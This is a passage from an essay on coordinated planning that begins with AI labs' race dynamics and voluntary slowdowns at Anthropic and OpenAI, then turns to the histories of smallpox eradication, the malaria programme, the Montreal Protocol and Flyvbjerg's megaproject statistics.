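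Meanwhile the race got faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic with unusual access to its data and staff. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. The estimate shows how fast Anthropic was moving when Amodei wrote his essay. It doesn't show that the company broke a promise, because nearly all of the period came before the essay and he hadn't promised to slow down alone.

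Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that this did make METR's work harder to check, but that publishing the details could show others how to go faster. Szilard had faced a similar choice about publishing in 1939. Secrecy may slow competitors, but it also keeps them from seeing whether anyone is holding back.

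On 30 November Amodei announced some restraint of his own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it to improve later ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

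This is more restraint than the single-round model predicts, since Anthropic held back without any guarantee that others would. It is harder to tell how much it held back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic kept releasing products through the autumn. Smaller research projects continued too, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker* still concludes that something was postponed, because in October, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors about the delay, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

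In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei hopes that good behaviour will spread through a "race to the top", in which recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running both the race to the top and the race for the lead, and drawing others into both. If Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, as he believes, spreading them does little to make up for the extra speed.

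A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also acknowledges that the company makes safety decisions without knowing its rivals' standards, and that its pause in September hurt its competitive position. These are the two difficulties in the race model, and both companies now want governments to address them.

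Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, but The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90. The gap suggests how much difference a common rule would make. Amodei still rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Szilard wrote to Roosevelt for much the same reason.

Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made a safety law more likely, but at the start of December Congress was still negotiating narrower bills on exports of AI chips. Anthropic planned to begin the delayed training in January, or later if it wasn't satisfied with its safeguards.

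## Large plans that met their goals

Rivals sometimes cooperate for years and achieve their goal. In 1958, during the nuclear arms race, the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American doctor, Donald Henderson, ran the programme.

### How WHO got rid of smallpox

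Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. In 1796 Edward Jenner had shown how to prevent it, and by 1936 the Soviet Union had eliminated it at home, so a method already existed. It was still uncertain whether a plan could bring that method to every place that still had the virus.

WHO's member states adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959, but *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* describes progress up to 1966 as limited. In 1966 the member states allocated $2.4 million for a more serious attempt. The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme began in January 1967 and aimed to finish in ten years.

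Its first strategy was to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in each country. Let $R_0$ be the number of people a patient would infect if nobody were immune, and $v$ the share of people who are immune. If the immune people are evenly spread, each patient infects on average

$$R = R_0\,(1-v)$$

others, and the disease dies out when $R$ is below 1. Estimates of $R_0$ for smallpox mostly lie between 3.5 and 6. If it is 5, the disease dies out once more than 80% of people are immune.

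This worked in some countries but not in those where smallpox was most common. *Smallpox* notes that many of these countries were newly independent and had little refrigerated storage for vaccine. Even very high coverage sometimes failed. In Central Java, vaccinators had reached more than 95% of 23 million people by 1969, yet *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports over 1,700 cases there that year, nearly all among the people they had missed. With 95% coverage, the formula gives an $R$ of 0.25 if the other 5%, more than a million people, were evenly spread. In a settlement where half the people were unvaccinated, $R$ would be 2.5.

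WHO's experts responded by asking for 100% coverage. Vaccinators raised their totals by vaccinating schoolchildren again and again, because schoolchildren were easy to find.

In December 1966 a vaccine shortage led William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, to a better way of stopping smallpox. He asked missionaries by radio to report any cases near them, and his team vaccinated the people around each case. The outbreaks stopped within months, although the team had vaccinated no more than about half of the population.

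Foege's method suited the disease. Patients usually become infectious around the time they develop an easily recognised rash. The people they infect take 10 to 14 days to fall ill, and vaccination in the first few days after exposure still protects most of them. A team that finds a case quickly therefore has time to prevent the next ones. If $R_0$ is 5, the team has to prevent more than four-fifths of the infections each patient would otherwise cause, which is much easier than vaccinating four-fifths of a country.

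According to *Smallpox Eradication*, the main obstacle in India was persuading health officials that finding and containing outbreaks would work better than mass vaccination. At one stage, more than 150,000 field workers searched for smallpox, and they found thousands of unrecorded outbreaks. India reported about 188,000 cases in 1974, the most for more than twenty years. A minister who judged the programme by that number might have cancelled it, but India had its last case in May 1975.

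The last smallpox outbreak spread among nomads in Ethiopia and Somalia while the two countries were at war. Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali port of Merca, developed the last natural case on 26 October 1977 and survived. The programme missed its ten-year target by about ten months. An independent commission certified the eradication in December 1979, and WHO's member states declared it on 8 May 1980.

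The programme cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1979, or $23 million a year, and the countries with smallpox paid about two-thirds of it. By common estimates, the world has since saved more than $1 billion a year on vaccination, quarantine and treatment.

The eradication of smallpox meets the definition of control better than almost anything else in the historical record. The goal was written down beforehand, and the result matched it and has lasted for almost half a century. Richer countries had eliminated smallpox on their own, but without a global campaign the virus would probably have survived for much longer in places with weak health services.

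The eradication of smallpox could still be undone. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had come from a university laboratory. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* reports that WHO's members resolved in 1996 to destroy the remaining stocks of the virus by 1999, but laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold them. Because countries stopped vaccinating after eradication, fewer people now have immunity to mpox, a related virus that spread to more than 100 countries in 2022.

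### Malaria, under the same organisation

In 1955 WHO had launched a larger programme to eradicate malaria, but in 1969 it gave up eradication as a short-term global goal. The main weapon was the insecticide DDT, which workers sprayed on the inside walls of houses to kill mosquitoes that rested there after biting. One treatment lasted more than six months, so two a year were enough.

Planners were confident partly because of a successful campaign in Greece and partly because of a mathematical model by the British malariologist George Macdonald, as *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* describes. The malaria parasite has to develop inside a mosquito for about ten days before the mosquito can pass it on. If a share $p$ of mosquitoes survives each day, the amount of transmission is proportional to

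$$\frac{p^{10}}{-\ln p}.$$

The numerator is the share of mosquitoes that survive the ten days, and dividing by $-\ln p$ multiplies this by the average time they have left to bite people. If 10% of mosquitoes normally die each day and DDT raises this to 30%, transmission falls by a factor of about 42. Halving the number of mosquitoes by draining marshes would only halve transmission.

The same formula helps explain where the programme failed. In a place where $R_0$ is 20, a 42-fold reduction brings $R$ to about 0.5, and malaria dies out. In 2007, David Smith and colleagues estimated $R_0$ for 121 African populations and found a median of 115. Dividing that by 42 leaves $R$ at 2.7, so malaria continues to spread. Planners in 1955 did not have these estimates, but critics were already objecting that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa. Although the programme was called global,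 it left out most of the region from the start, according to *The Global Health System*.

Some mosquitoes in Greece had also become resistant to DDT by 1951, which supporters of eradication took as a reason to hurry. If resistance lowers the mosquitoes' daily death rate from 30% to 15%, spraying cuts transmission less than threefold, and $R$ in the easier place rises to about 7. In southern Mexico, mosquitoes avoided contact with the insecticide. The parasite became resistant to chloroquine, the main drug. The smallpox vaccine had no comparable problem, and a single dose protected people for years.

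Malaria is also much harder to detect than smallpox. Its fever resembles many others, so a health worker has to look for parasites in a drop of blood under a microscope. Some carriers have no symptoms, and one species of the parasite can lie dormant in the liver for months or years. Smallpox marked its victims' skin, and the vaccine left a scar, so an untrained person could check who had been ill and who was protected.

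*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) argues that the organisation made these difficulties worse. Its leaders assumed that they already knew everything they needed to and that further research was unnecessary. They wanted every country to follow the central plan exactly, and they preferred to train new staff because experienced malariologists kept adapting it to local conditions. They also abandoned older methods such as draining marshes. *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS* attributes this oversimplified approach to the urgency of a humanitarian campaign.

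Sri Lanka recorded only 17 cases of malaria in 1963, and it had largely stopped spraying. According to Nájera and colleagues, malariologists had known for decades that epidemics returned there periodically, yet the country's surveillance system failed to react to four years of clear deterioration. By 1969 Sri Lanka had more than half a million cases. Money was also short, because the United States, which had provided more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing in 1963.

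The programme still did a lot of good. *The Global Health System* reports considerable success in 25 countries, mostly richer ones and islands. In Brazil, cases fell from 6 million to 37,000, according to *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy*. India had about 75 million cases a year before spraying and a tiny fraction of that by the early 1960s, but the number was back above 6 million in 1976. *A sticky situation* argues that countries that eliminated malaria have been surprisingly good at keeping it out.

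The diseases differed too much for us to conclude that flexible planners succeeded and rigid ones failed. Malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly in Africa, despite better drugs, insecticide-treated bed nets and decades of more flexible programmes. Even a perfectly run campaign in 1955 would almost certainly have failed in Africa. But better surveillance could have made Sri Lanka's epidemic much smaller.

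The smallpox planners also learned from the malaria programme. Nájera and colleagues describe how the planners gave countries principles and examples instead of orders, and continued research throughout.

### The ozone layer

Smallpox and malaria had been killing people for thousands of years. When scientists first warned about the ozone layer, the harm existed only in their calculations. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how chlorine from CFCs, the refrigerants Midgley had introduced, destroys ozone in the stratosphere:

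$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$$
$$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom again. Molina and Rowland calculated that continued CFC production at the same rate would eventually destroy about 7% to 13% of the ozone layer. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978.

The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual ozone loss at about 16% in 1979 but only 2% to 4% in 1984. In 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley had been falling by about a third each spring. No model had predicted this, because none included the reactions on icy clouds in the polar stratosphere. American satellites had also recorded the low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. The chemists had correctly predicted which chemical would destroy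 ozone, but not where the loss would be greatest or how quickly it would happen.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and poorer countries got ten more years. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that didn't join. In the race model, this lowered the payoff for racing while others held back, since a country outside the treaty would lose most of its customers. In 1990 the members also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs.

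The original cuts were too small to stop chlorine from rising in the stratosphere. But the Protocol required members to review the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority could tighten the cuts for everyone without a new treaty. Members agreed in 1990 to end production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Every country has since joined, and members have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances.

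In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues modelled a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year. In their model, 17% of the world's 1980 ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. This comparison probably exaggerates the treaty's effect, since people would have noticed the damage and some governments would have acted alone. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so late action would have left much of the damage in place.

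Recovery is slow for the same reason. In 2022 an international scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), another UN agency. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) now puts the Antarctic date in the 2070s. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

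The amount of chlorine and bromine in the air is a steadier measure of progress than the size of the ozone hole, which is a poor guide in any one year. Over Antarctica, the excess of these chemicals above their level before the hole first appeared has fallen by about a third since 2000. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992 (IT-Online, *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992*, 2025), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office, attributes the size of the 2026 hole mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air. In ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), Newman estimates that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

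Scientists have also detected at least one breach. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising when they should have been falling. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had dropped again. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that the damage by then was probably very small, but that continued production for foam could have delayed recovery by about two years.

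A legal loophole has turned out to matter more. The Protocol exempts ozone-destroying substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because negotiators believed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues found that both assumptions were wrong. According to their figures, reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, about 3.6% escapes, and at current rates the leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Members could close the loophole the way they tightened the earlier limits.

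Rocket launches are a newer threat to the ozone layer. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* estimates that 884 launches a year would thin the layer by 0.17%. That is small beside the 2% still missing because of CFCs, but the launch industry is growing. Scientists may also find such problems harder to notice because the network that measures ozone is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

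Many manufacturers eventually replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. A common one warms the climate about 1,500 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century. Scientists had expected this, and by 1997 governments had listed HFCs among the greenhouse gases in a climate treaty. The switch still reduced warming, because the main CFC in refrigerators was several times worse for the climate.

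In 2016, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. According to WMO, 164 parties have ratified the amendment. The members took 29 years to deal with a known side effect, but they did not need a new institution to do it.

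### Five conditions, and whether malaria met them

Neither effort succeeded under its original plan. WHO's initial vaccination target did not work, and the first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak. Both efforts had advantages that let them recover, and comparing them with the malaria programme helps check which advantages mattered.

A clear, measurable target helps only if the measurements are good, as the vaccination figures from Central Java showed. Anyone could understand zero smallpox cases or a fixed percentage cut in CFCs. Malaria planners also had a precise target, the end of transmission, with numerical thresholds for when to stop spraying. Their experts told countries to use these thresholds with judgement, but managers treated them as permission to move to the next stage.

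**Quick feedback** separates the successes from the failures much better. A smallpox team knew within weeks whether it had stopped an outbreak. The ozone layer takes most of a century to recover, but scientists can measure CFCs in the air every month, so they can tell much sooner whether countries are keeping their promises. In Sri Lanka, malaria spread for years before the authorities responded.

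**Few decisive actors.** Of the three cases, ozone depended most clearly on a few decisive actors. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Smallpox programmes depended on many governments, though only a handful of countries still had the disease by the mid-1970s. The malaria programme relied on a few funders, which hurt it when the largest stopped paying. It also needed millions of households to let sprayers in twice a year.

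**A substitute that works**

Refrigerator makers could change the gas and still sell refrigerators. The smallpox vaccine worked nearly everywhere. Malaria planners also had an excellent tool, but it gradually stopped working, and they had discouraged the use of others.

The smallpox and ozone plans left room for revision. Smallpox teams could replace mass vaccination with searches for cases, and members of the Montreal Protocol could vote for deeper cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The WHO malaria programme, by contrast, treated local changes as a lack of discipline. China, which remained outside WHO until the early 1970s, developed its own approach of finding and treating cases, and eventually eliminated malaria.

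The malaria campaign therefore lacked quick feedback and room to revise, and gradually lost its effective tool. Three cases are too few to establish which of these was decisive, particularly since two were chosen because they succeeded. The wider record of disease eradication is much worse, and smallpox is still the only human disease that has been eradicated. Campaigns against hookworm and yellow fever in the early twentieth century, and against yaws in the 1950s and 1960s, all failed to eradicate their targets. Yellow fever turned out to circulate among forest monkeys, which vaccinators could not reach.

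Polio is a useful test because it meets some of the conditions. The vaccine is cheap, the virus has no animal host and the target is clear. Since 1988 a global programme has cut cases of paralysis by more than 99%. But only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread widely before anyone detects it. The programme originally aimed to eradicate polio by 2000, but the wild virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. This suggests that feedback matters, although war and distrust of vaccinators in those countries also allowed polio to persist.

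### How often large projects go to plan

The Danish economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg has tried to find out how often large projects succeed without choosing famous cases. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, describes an "iron law of megaprojects", which he sums up as "over budget, over time, over and over again". A book that he published with the journalist Dan Gardner in 2023 gives results from more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, including dams, railways, computer systems and Olympic Games:

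| Result | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| On or under budget | 47.9% |
| On budget and on time | 8.5% |
| On budget, on time and with the promised benefits | 0.5% |

So only one project in 200 did everything its planners had said it would. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late* (2018) cites similar findings from Edward Merrow's study of 318 large industrial projects, most of which counted as failures on schedule, budget and performance.

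These figures are good evidence about how well people forecast, but much weaker evidence about whether they get what they want. The smallpox programme finished late, so it would be among the 99.5%. So would the Sydney Opera House, which cost about fifteen times its original budget and opened ten years late, though few people in Sydney would want to be without it. Some of Flyvbjerg's critics argue for judging large projects over a longer period and counting benefits to people beyond the original investors. That is reasonable, though it also makes it easier to excuse a bad project by pointing to benefits still to come.

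Many of the forecasts were dishonest. Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) includes "strategic misrepresentation", in which promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval. Honest forecasts can also lead to overruns when the projects with the lowest estimates are chosen, which Flyvbjerg calls the "survival of the unfittest". Suppose that ten proposed bridges will each cost 100 million, and that engineers' estimates range from 60 to 140 million with no overall bias. A government that builds the three with the lowest estimates will see all three go over budget.

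Results also vary greatly by type of project. In the 2023 figures, the average cost overrun was about 1% for solar power, 120% for nuclear power and 157% for the Olympics. Flyvbjerg argues that solar projects do better because their builders install the same panel thousands of times and learn as they go, while a nuclear plant is often the only one its builders will work on for years. Solar farms are also simpler to build, but the smallpox campaign fits the same pattern, since its teams repeated the same search and containment in thousands of villages.

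### Bounded problems and whole societies

The ozone treaty was a choice about the future of the whole world, because it prevented severe ozone loss that would have changed farming, health and life outdoors in every country for longer than most constitutions last. A sceptic could still object that removing one virus and one family of chemicals is far from choosing where a civilisation goes. The objection has some force, since the treaty's negotiators did not choose what kind of world people would go on to build.

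Deliberate planning can also succeed when it covers several problems. The leaders of Meiji Japan changed their country's army, schools, banks and industry within a generation, partly by treating each as a separate task. Breaking a large aim into smaller, well-defined problems may be one of the better ways to pursue it.

But these successes had two advantages that a plan for a whole society rarely has. First, almost everyone agreed on the aim, because no country wanted smallpox or more ultraviolet light. People disagree about how religious, equal or populous their country should be, so a plan for a whole society may have no single aim to judge the result by. Second, the problems changed little in response to the plans. Smallpox did not evolve a way around the vaccine, and chlorine reacts with ozone in the same way whatever governments decide. In other campaigns, mosquitoes adapted to DDT and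 parents in China hid births.

Solving bounded problems one after another does not guarantee a chosen overall outcome, because the solutions affect one another. Vaccines, antibiotics, cleaner water and the spraying of DDT helped keep children alive, and the world's population rose from about 3 billion in 1960 to 4.4 billion in 1980. The doctors and engineers responsible succeeded in reducing deaths, but few had set out to increase the population. By the 1970s several governments, including China's, were treating population growth as an emergency.
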